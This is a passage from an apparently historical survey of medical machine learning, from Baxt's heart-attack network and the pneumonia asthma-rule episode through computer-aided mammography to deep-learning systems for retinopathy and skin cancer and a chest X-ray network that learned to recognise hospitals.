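The drawback is that an individual weight no longer has a clear medical meaning. In a network with eight hidden units, fever has eight weights, and some may be positive and others negative. Each hidden unit combines fever with every other finding before passing the result on, so the effect of fever on the output depends on the patient's other findings. Two networks that start from different random weights can also make similar predictions with quite different final weights.

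A flexible model with enough weights can also fit chance patterns in a few hundred patient records, and it then does worse on new patients. To guard against this overfitting, researchers hold back some of the patients' records and stop training when errors on those records begin to rise.

### Baxt's network for heart attacks

The best-known medical network of the period diagnosed heart attacks in people who came to an emergency department with chest pain. William Baxt, an emergency physician, trained a first version on half of a group of 356 patients and tested it on the rest. Baxt (1990) reported in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* that it identified 92% of the patients with heart attacks and 96% of those without. When Baxt removed every patient whose electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, showed the attack, the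 network still identified 80% of the remaining heart attacks.

Baxt's 1991 study was a stronger test because the network was finished before the patients arrived. The study covered 331 consecutive adults with pain in the front of the chest at a university hospital. The network used 20 items from each patient's history, symptoms, examination and electrocardiogram, and Baxt compared its answers with the doctors' answers.

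| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Doctors | 77.7% | 84.7% |

These figures rest on few heart attacks. The percentages are consistent with a total of 36, of which the network missed one and the doctors missed eight. With so few cases, the network's true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from about 85% to nearly 100%. A larger study in 1996 gave the result some support. According to the systematic review *Applications of machine learning to undifferentiated chest pain in the emergency department*, the network had a sensitivity and specificity of 96% in 1,070 patients, while the doctors had 73.3% sensitivity and 81.1% specificity.

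That study also took place in a single hospital. In 1997, Kennedy and colleagues tested their own network at more than one centre and found a smaller advantage. The network was right in 73.6% of cases, compared with 65.1% for the doctors. A blood test for myoglobin, a protein that injured muscle releases, did better than both at 82.4%, but it relied on samples taken hours later. The prospective part of the study included only 86 patients.

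Baxt also changed the network's inputs and watched its output to study what it had learned. Some clinical findings had two quite different typical effects on the diagnosis. Baxt (1994), in *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction*, traced this to the way a finding's effect depended on which others the patient had. Some of these associations differed from what medical schools taught. The network may have found something doctors had overlooked, or it may have picked up a peculiarity of one hospital's patients, and inspecting it could not show which.

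Despite its good results, the network did not come into ordinary use. More than ten years after the first study, Baxt, Shofer and colleagues (2002), in *A neural computational aid to the diagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, still described it as a potential aid. They had shown that it stayed accurate when an average of 5% of its inputs were missing, which matters in a busy emergency department, but doubts about such networks had never been only about accuracy.

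### The objections of 1990 to 1995

The central complaint, that doctors could not inspect a network's reasoning as they could read MYCIN's rules, appeared as early as 1990 in Hart and Wyatt's *Evaluating Black-boxes as Medical Decision Aids*. Wyatt's *Nervous about Artificial Neural Networks?* followed in the *Lancet* in 1995, accompanying a series of articles on the method. The objections in the two papers were that networks were opaque, that their builders had tested them on too few patients, and that nobody had shown they were better than simpler statistics.

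Baxt's study shows why the last two objections were strong. It compared the network with doctors, so it could show that a computer might help in an emergency department, but not that a neural network was necessary. The Leeds program had also beaten hospital doctors by a wide margin, using only Simple Bayes. If logistic regression had done as well on Baxt's patients, a hospital could have had the same benefit from a formula anyone could check.

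Opacity also makes small tests more worrying. If a doctor can read a formula and every weight in it makes medical sense, that is some evidence that it will work on the next patient. Doctors can't check a network this way, so they must rely almost entirely on test results. A good result on one hospital's patients is weak evidence of how the network will perform elsewhere.

### Eight ways to predict death from pneumonia

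A project in Pittsburgh made the comparison that Baxt's study lacked. It aimed to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money. The team included Gregory Cooper and Bruce Buchanan, who had both worked on MYCIN. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about one in ten of whom had died.

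The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took a day to train. Another model consisted of IF-THEN rules that a computer had learned from the patient records instead of taking from experts. One rule predicted that a patient under 23 with a reasonable blood oxygen level would survive. The program also gave each rule a certainty factor based on how often the rule had been right.

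Each model selected the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, and the researchers counted deaths among them as errors. When each model selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other across the full range examined, from 10% to 60% of patients. The neural network, logistic regression and a method that divides patients into groups had the lowest error rates. The differences were so small that the team estimated it would take at least 27,000 test patients, and on average about 450,000, to confirm one between logistic regression and another model.

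The models differed far more in size. The smallest needed nine facts about the patient and ten numbers, few enough to print on a card. The rule sets averaged 204 rules each, so even the model considered readable took some effort to read. Cooper and colleagues considered the neural network's opacity a practical weakness because it was hard to find out what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the training data.

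### The asthma rule

The project became famous for an episode that the 1997 report does not mention. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural networks, described it in 2015 with a different group of co-authors. According to their paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues), the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

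The pattern was real because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records show only the 5% and the 11%. A model trained on them will score asthma as a good sign, and a hospital that follows the model will send home the patients who most need treatment.

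The researchers had known that their data could mislead in this way, because the records covered only people in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that training any model on such records means assuming that patients who seldom die in hospital would be just as safe at home. Their rules looked good by the usual measure, since only 15 of the 1,521 test patients they labelled low risk had died. The asthma rule showed that the assumption was false for at least one group of patients.

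Further standard testing would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients seldom die in hospitals that send them to intensive care, and a model that has learned this pattern scores better on those hospitals' records. Someone with medical knowledge had to read the rule to see that it was dangerous.

The team reasoned that if the rules had picked up this pattern, the neural network must have learned it too. The team could have repaired the network by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining it without asthmatic patients. Caruana and colleagues say the team set the network aside because it couldn't tell what else might need repair. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially careful treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team instead chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also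 learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

Misleading data had affected the rules, the logistic regression and, almost certainly, the network, but people could find and correct the mistakes in the readable models before a patient was harmed. MYCIN's builders had wanted readability for a different reason, to explain a piece of advice to the doctor receiving it. A doctor who asked why the model had called one patient low-risk might not have noticed the problem, particularly if the patient was young and had no other illness.

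Reading one model also does not reliably show what another has learned. The rule learner had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. In a later interpretable model of the same data, both seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients also got care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the old network had probably learned these patterns too, without anyone knowing.

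This account is limited as evidence because it appeared about twenty years after the event, in a paper promoting a new kind of interpretable model. It also describes a decision researchers made before any trial had begun, so it doesn't show how practising doctors would have reacted to the network.

### How much accuracy did the readable models give up?

Caruana and colleagues present the choice as a sacrifice of accuracy. They report that the network had an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's two sets of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other set, the gap was about 0.02.

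The larger gap matches results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had been treated at home. The researchers built 11 models to predict any "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or an emergency such as respiratory failure that led to intensive care. They trained the models on up to 1,601 patients and tested them on the other 686, of whom 79 had a dire outcome. The table shows five of the models.

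| Model | AUC, trained on 800 patients | AUC, trained on 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Network with extra training targets | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Learned rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The best network owed its lead partly to being trained to predict both dire outcomes and related facts from the records, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay. These facts are unknown when a patient arrives, so they could not serve as inputs, but predicting them helped the network learn to recognise degrees of illness.

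Logistic regression did worse when trained on twice as much data, which suggests that something went wrong in that version. Cooper and colleagues suspected their method of choosing variables. The final formula contained 102 variables. If dire outcomes were as common in the training group as in the test group, there were fewer than two dire outcomes per variable, which makes overfitting likely. With 800 patients, the gap between logistic regression and the best network was only 0.033.

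Choosing the final rule model, which was also readable, meant giving up even less accuracy. It had 35 rules and used 22 variables, while the best network averaged the output of ten separate networks with about 15,000 weights each. The network's AUC was 0.012 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even a small gain could be worth having. At one setting, the network would have sent 394 of the test patients home, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. The researchers estimated that reducing admissions on this scale could save pneumonia patients seen in American emergency departments, and their insurers, about $1.5 billion a year if doctors followed the network's advice. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes they would have done equally well at home, an assumption that had failed for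 patients with asthma.

Reviews of the wider literature reached similar conclusions. Dreiseitl and Ohno-Machado (2002), in *Logistic Regression and Artificial Neural Network Classification Models*, examined 72 papers that compared logistic regression with neural networks on medical data. The two methods performed about equally well in most cases, and the network did better in most of the rest. Some individual comparisons favoured networks more strongly. *Comparison of machine learning techniques with classical statistical models* found that a network was consistently the best at predicting deaths, but concluded that the nature of the data mattered more than the method.

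Part of the apparent advantage may come from weak studies. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models*, collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies between logistic regression and machine-learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. Machine learning performed better on average only in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias.

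The pneumonia project suggests why hidden layers often gained so little. For the first study, clinical experts had chosen 46 findings that they knew or suspected were linked to death. They had also divided measurements such as temperature into medically meaningful ranges, which lets even a simple formula treat both high and low values as dangerous. The logistic regression included nine combinations of findings, such as age with cancer. People had thus done by hand much of what a hidden layer does automatically. Simple models lose this advantage when the input is raw data such as the pixels of an image, because no expert can write down a short list of useful variables for it.

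### Computer-aided mammography

The first wide use of neural networks in medicine involved images. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The system drew a radiologist's attention to suspicious parts of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast (FDA, 1998). It scanned the film into a computer and displayed its marks on a small screen. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* reports that the computer contained a neural network. The radiologist still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

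*FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, in Oncology NEWS International, reported that radiologists found almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, compared with about 80 without it. But the studies that led to approval used selected mammograms. In ordinary screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer, so nearly all the marks a radiologist sees are false alarms. Studies of collections rich in cancers can show that the marks help radiologists find tumours, but they are much less useful for learning how radiologists cope with false marks day after day.

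About 10% of American mammography facilities had bought such software within three years. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for its use, and the software spread rapidly. By 2015 radiologists used it for most screening mammograms in the United States, at a cost of more than 400 million dollars a year, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues, 2015).

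Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the software in everyday practice in 2007. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had started using the software between 1998 and 2002. The table compares those seven before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |
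| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. According to the National Cancer Institute, the researchers estimated that for each additional woman whose cancer the software helped find, 156 healthy women were recalled for more tests and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

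Supporters of the software had some grounds for doubting these results. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms at the seven facilities after the change, too few to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity, and the radiologists had used the software for 18 months on average. Another study, led by Gromet, found that the software raised sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Evidence from England, where two people normally read each mammogram, was also encouraging. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* describes a randomised trial with 31,057 women, in which one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women.

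The 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues was large enough to answer the complaint about numbers. It examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, when the software was no longer new. Neither sensitivity (85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it) nor specificity differed significantly. The software was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, but no more diagnoses of invasive cancer. Facilities chose whether to use the software, so their patients or radiologists might have differed in ways that hid a benefit. However, MDedge, a medical news service, reported that radiologists who worked both at facilities with the software and at facilities without it had lower sensitivity when they used it.

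The ImageChecker spread even though it marked locations without giving a reason. Radiologists could look at the marked spot and judge for themselves, and Medicare payments gave clinics a motive to buy it. Its history fits Wyatt's complaint about missing proof of benefit much better than the complaint about black boxes. Fenton's commentary on the 2015 results, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, urged Congress to end the payments and argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice.

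## Why deep learning took over medical image reading, 2012 to 2020

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the standard way to analyse medical images by about 2017. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 308 papers, 242 of which had appeared in 2016 or January 2017. Most medical networks of the 1990s had worked from a short list of findings that people had chosen, whereas the new ones learned useful patterns directly from the pixels.

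Researchers began working on convolutional networks, the type that now dominates image reading, in the late 1970s, and in 1995 Lo and colleagues used one with four layers to find nodules in X-rays. But the method spread only when researchers had better training techniques, far more images and faster computers. By 2017 most Western hospitals had stored their scans in digital archives for at least a decade. Graphics processors, chips developed for video games, can do many simple calculations at once. Litjens and colleagues report that deep networks train 10 to 30 times faster on these chips than on ordinary processors, which cuts a month of training to between one and three days.

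The turning point came in 2012, when a convolutional network beat its rivals by a large margin in a contest to recognise objects in everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Medical researchers soon adopted the same approach.

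### A convolution, step by step

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. The image could be a five-by-five-pixel patch of a retinal photograph, with brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white). The dark pixels in this patch show a haemorrhage, a small bleed.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
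| Row 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The filter covers three pixels by three. Its left column contains three 1s, its middle column three 0s and its right column three -1s. At each position, the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results:

1. With the filter in the top left corner, the pixels under the 1s add up to 24 and those under the -1s also add up to 24. The result is 24 − 24 = 0.
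2. One pixel further right, the 1s cover column 2 and the -1s cover column 4, where the haemorrhage begins. The result is 24 − 6 = 18.
3. One more pixel to the right, the result is again 24 − 6 = 18.
4. The filter then returns to the left edge, one row lower, and the process repeats.

The nine positions give a new grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Middle | 0 | 12 | 12 |
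| Bottom | 0 | 6 | 6 |

High numbers show where a bright area has a darker one to its right. They shrink towards the bottom, where the haemorrhage ends. The network then adds a bias and replaces any negative total with 0. With a bias of -10, the top row becomes 0, 8, 8; the middle row becomes 0, 2, 2; and the bottom row becomes all zeros. Many networks then apply pooling, which often means keeping only the largest number in each block. If the block is this whole grid, that number is 8, and it would still be 8 if the haemorrhage began one pixel further left.

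A colour image has three values per pixel, so a filter of this size needs 27 weights and a bias, however large the image is. An ordinary hidden unit connected to every pixel of a 299-by-299-pixel colour image would need 268,203 weights, and it could not apply what it learned about one part of the image to another. The filter weights usually start as random numbers, and backpropagation adjusts them after each error, as it did in the older networks, so nobody chooses them by hand.

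The first layer has many filters, and the second layer applies its own filters to the grids that the first produces. A second-layer filter might combine four kinds of edge and give a high number where they surround a small dark spot. A later filter might combine the spot with its colour and the absence of a blood vessel running through it, which is close to what an ophthalmologist means by a haemorrhage. Each layer also draws on a wider area of the original image. With three-by-three filters, a filter in the second layer covers five by five pixels, and one in the third covers seven by seven. The last layers convert these patterns into a probability of disease.

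Real networks follow this progression only roughly. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) reviews ways of visualising what each layer responds to, and finds edges and bars in the early layers, then textures, then objects. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on medical images, starting from random weights, and it did not develop the usual edge filters. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) is therefore too strong in stating that edge filters always appear in the first layer, whatever the training data.

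### Why nobody could write the rules

An ophthalmologist can easily state a rule about haemorrhages, such as that a patient with many of them should see a specialist. MYCIN could have used such a rule by asking the doctor whether the retina had many, just as Pathfinder relied on pathologists to enter what they saw. Replacing the doctor's answer with a calculation on the image's pixels is the hard part.

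If the expert defines a haemorrhage as a dark red patch, the programmer has to turn "dark" into a number. A cut-off of 5 works for the patch above, but in a dim photograph the healthy retina might have a brightness of 4 and the haemorrhage 1. Comparing each patch with its surroundings solves this problem, but the program will also mark blood vessels, dust on the lens and the naturally darker centre of the retina. Each exception needs another rule, and the expert has never had to list the exceptions because they recognise a haemorrhage at a glance.

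From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built rule-based systems for particular image-reading tasks by combining edge detectors with methods for fitting lines and circles. Litjens and colleagues compare these to the expert systems of the same period and call both brittle. From the late 1990s, a compromise became popular in which researchers designed measurements of the image, known as handcrafted features, and a computer learned from examples how to weigh them. Deep learning mainly replaced this compromise, which already depended on training data.

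### Starting from everyday photographs

Few medical researchers had a million labelled images, so many started with a network already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its last layer, which sorted photographs into everyday categories, with one for the diseases of interest, then continued training on medical images. This is called transfer learning. They expected that the edges and textures the network had learned to detect in photographs of dogs and cars would also help it read retinal images.

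Raghu and colleagues tested how much this helped on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives some of their results for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes. ResNet-50 is a standard network designed for everyday photographs, and the researchers built the two CBR networks as smaller alternatives.

| Network | Weights | Medical training images | AUC from a random start | AUC after ImageNet training |
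|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | about 200,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | about 200,000 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 5,000 | 0.936 | 0.939 |

With plenty of medical images, pretraining on ImageNet added almost nothing to accuracy, and a small network did nearly as well as one twenty times its size. With only 5,000 images, the large network gained more from pretraining, but the small one barely changed. Results on chest X-rays were mixed. The networks mostly reused what their lowest layers had learned from ImageNet, though pretraining also made later training faster. According to *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022), another group later found that transfer helped when both the network and the collection of everyday photographs were much larger, with up to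 380 million weights and 300 million images.

### From writing rules to labelling cases

Hospital archives held millions of images but few usable labels. Radiologists had recorded their findings as free text, which software could not easily convert into categories, so researchers usually asked specialists to label the images again. Acquiring expert knowledge therefore remained a bottleneck, though researchers now needed labels rather than rules.

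A Google project on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, shows how much labelling deep learning could take. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues paid 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade 128,175 photographs, each three to seven times. The graders averaged 9,774 images each, or about 528,000 grades in total. If each grade took 30 seconds, the work would have required about 4,400 hours, or a little over two years for one person working full time. The first 15 person-years of work on INTERNIST-1 had covered more than 500 diseases, while Google's labels covered only diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina.

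Labelling images is easier for experts than writing rules, because they can give a judgement without explaining it, but they still disagree. In one widely used set of lung scans, four radiologists marked nodules, and all four accepted only a quarter of the marks. In Google's main test set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the images that the majority judged to need a referral. A network trained on such labels learns to predict what specialists would say, and Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do badly on subtle signs that most specialists miss.

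### Diabetic retinopathy in the laboratory and the clinic

Google's network had to identify "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or swelling near the centre of the retina. The researchers compared its answers with the majority opinion of seven or eight ophthalmologists on two sets of photographs not used in training, one from American screening sites and the other from three French hospitals. The researchers tested two cut-offs, one chosen to limit false alarms and the other to miss few cases.

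| Photographs | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (9,963) | Few false alarms | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| American (9,963) | Few missed cases | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| French (1,748) | Few false alarms | 87.0% | 98.5% |
| French (1,748) | Few missed cases | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Researchers had tested earlier systems on the French photographs. One had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 59.4%, and another had 93.8% and 72.2%. Among 1,000 images without referable disease, these systems would raise 406 and 278 false alarms, compared with 61 for the network. The gap is very large, although the comparison is inexact because the studies used different reference standards.

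These figures leave out images too poor to grade. When the researchers counted them as needing a referral, specificity on the American set fell from 93.4% to 84.0% at the more sensitive cut-off. The researchers did not test whether using the network improved patients' care. They could not say which features it relied on, and they had not trained it to detect other eye diseases.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR, a system made by the company IDx. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software checked the quality of the pictures, prompted staff to retake them if necessary, and reported whether the patient had more than mild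 retinopathy, without a doctor reviewing the result.

The reference standard for IDx-DR was stricter than Google's. Professional photographers took further images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR identified 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, above the target of 85%, though the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 81.8%. Its specificity was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%, after correcting for the extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes whom the team had recruited to find enough cases. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first system it had allowed in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

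A nearly identical version of the IDx software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to better reference images, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company from seeing the results until the end.

The trial compared IDx-DR with a reading centre, so it did not measure how the patients' own doctors would have done. It also did not track whether patients with a positive result saw a specialist or kept more of their sight. It was not designed to assess other eye diseases, and IDx-DR did not flag six of the eleven patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a later randomised trial, autonomous screening raised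 the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%.

### Skin cancer and mammograms

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on skin images from a collection of 129,450, which covered 2,032 diseases. Earlier studies had typically used fewer than 1,000 images. The researchers then compared the network with at least 21 dermatologists on three sets of images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The dermatologists decided whether to biopsy or treat each growth, or to reassure the patient.

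| Task | Cancers | Harmless growths |
|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers or harmless keratoses | 65 | 70 |
| Melanomas or moles, ordinary photographs | 33 | 97 |
| Melanomas or moles, seen through a skin microscope | 71 | 40 |

The network's AUC was above 0.91 on each task. Most dermatologists fell below its curve, so some cut-off would have given the network a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than theirs. A clinic has to choose one cut-off in advance, which this comparison did not test. The dermatologists saw only an image, so they could not touch the skin, ask whether a mole had changed or look at the patient's other moles. Cancers made up between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of each set, a far higher share than among the spots that worry people in everyday life. Esteva and colleagues said the network still needed testing in real clinics, on the full range of skin problems.

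In mammography, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) compared Google's system with the original radiologists' decisions on past mammograms from Britain and the United States. The system's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' on the American images and 1.2 points lower on the British ones, and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 and 2.7 points lower. In a separate test against six radiologists, the system's AUC was 0.115 above their average. The researchers also simulated using the system as the second reader in British screening and estimated that it could cut the second reader's work by 88% without making the results worse.

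The 2020 study used only old images, and its American set contained extra cancers. It did not test how radiologists would behave when they saw the system's output, or whether screening with it would benefit women. It therefore could not rule out that the system would disappoint in everyday practice, as the ImageChecker did after its early results.

### Did rule-based systems give way?

Programs like MYCIN had faded about two decades before deep learning arrived, so neural networks did not push them out. Deep learning first succeeded at tasks those programs had never attempted. The four systems above read images, which MYCIN had left to people, and none of them chose a treatment from typed facts, as MYCIN had.

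"Gave way" is more accurate for image analysis, where learned features replaced handcrafted ones, though the change was incomplete. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the signs that ophthalmologists look for, including haemorrhages, fatty deposits and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), and a second program combines their outputs, rather than a single network that goes straight from pixels to a diagnosis. Most of the detectors are convolutional networks, but the one for microaneurysms is not. The decision to refer a patient also follows a rule written by people, based on American guidelines that recommend considering treatment for anyone with more than mild retinopathy.

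### Weighing the causes

The best-supported reason for the change in image reading is that neural networks performed better than older software. The French retinal photographs are the clearest evidence, because older systems had processed the same images and produced several times as many false alarms. The skin and mammography studies compared networks with doctors, so they show less about how much the networks improved on earlier software.

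The performance depended on data and computing power. The idea alone was not enough, as Lo's 1995 network showed. When Gulshan and colleagues trained their network on subsets of their data, performance improved with sample size up to about 60,000 images, more than most earlier researchers could have labelled or processed.

Keeping systems up to date probably mattered less. New drugs had quickly made MYCIN out of date, but a haemorrhage looks much the same from one decade to the next. But networks also need updating, because cameras change. When the makers of IDx-DR paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, they ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, as *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes.

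Fashion and commercial interest help explain the speed of the change. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* says that the retinopathy project began when several employees wondered whether the company's technologies could improve screening. The resulting paper had nearly 57,000 hits within a month, according to Retinal Physician's *Deep Learning to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google's retinopathy study and the skin cancer study both used Inception v3, a Google network. Litjens and colleagues could not tell whether researchers favoured it because it was better or because popular software packages offered it as a default.

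The choice of network often mattered less than knowledge of the task. In a public contest on diabetic retinopathy, many teams used the same type of network and got widely varying results. In another, on finding cancer in tissue slides, the best team kept the same network and raised its AUC from 0.92 to 0.99 by first correcting for differences in how laboratories had stained the slides.

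## How learned models failed in hospitals, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found serious faults in several medical models that had looked accurate in earlier tests. Some were neural networks that had learned shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are unrelated to the disease. Google's retinopathy network read photographs well but disrupted the clinics that used it. The most widely used of these models, a sepsis warning system, was a logistic regression, so its poor results are not evidence against neural networks.

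### The network that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a convolutional network to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai had taken most of its X-rays with portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The software that labelled its images also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

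The researchers trained the network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on other patients from both places, and then on the Indiana patients. The Indiana test is an external validation, which uses patients from places or times not included in the training data.

| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
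| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone because recognising the hospital helps only when the test includes both. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program scores images only by hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first will come from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 74% of the time, and the program will rank them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the program will rank half of these correctly by chance. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, which is what Zech and colleagues measured for such a program.

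A second network, trained only to name the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that staff place in the corner of the picture to show left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

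The researchers tested whether the pneumonia network exploited this by building five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, that differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
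| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted disease, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did worse on images from Indiana. Developers usually test a model on a random part of their own data. This exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because the test images carry the same tokens and come from the same hospitals, with the same rates of disease.

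The Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 0.815 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on images from only one hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, though they did worse at the other large hospital. A network trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that one department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

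### Ink on skin and letters on X-rays

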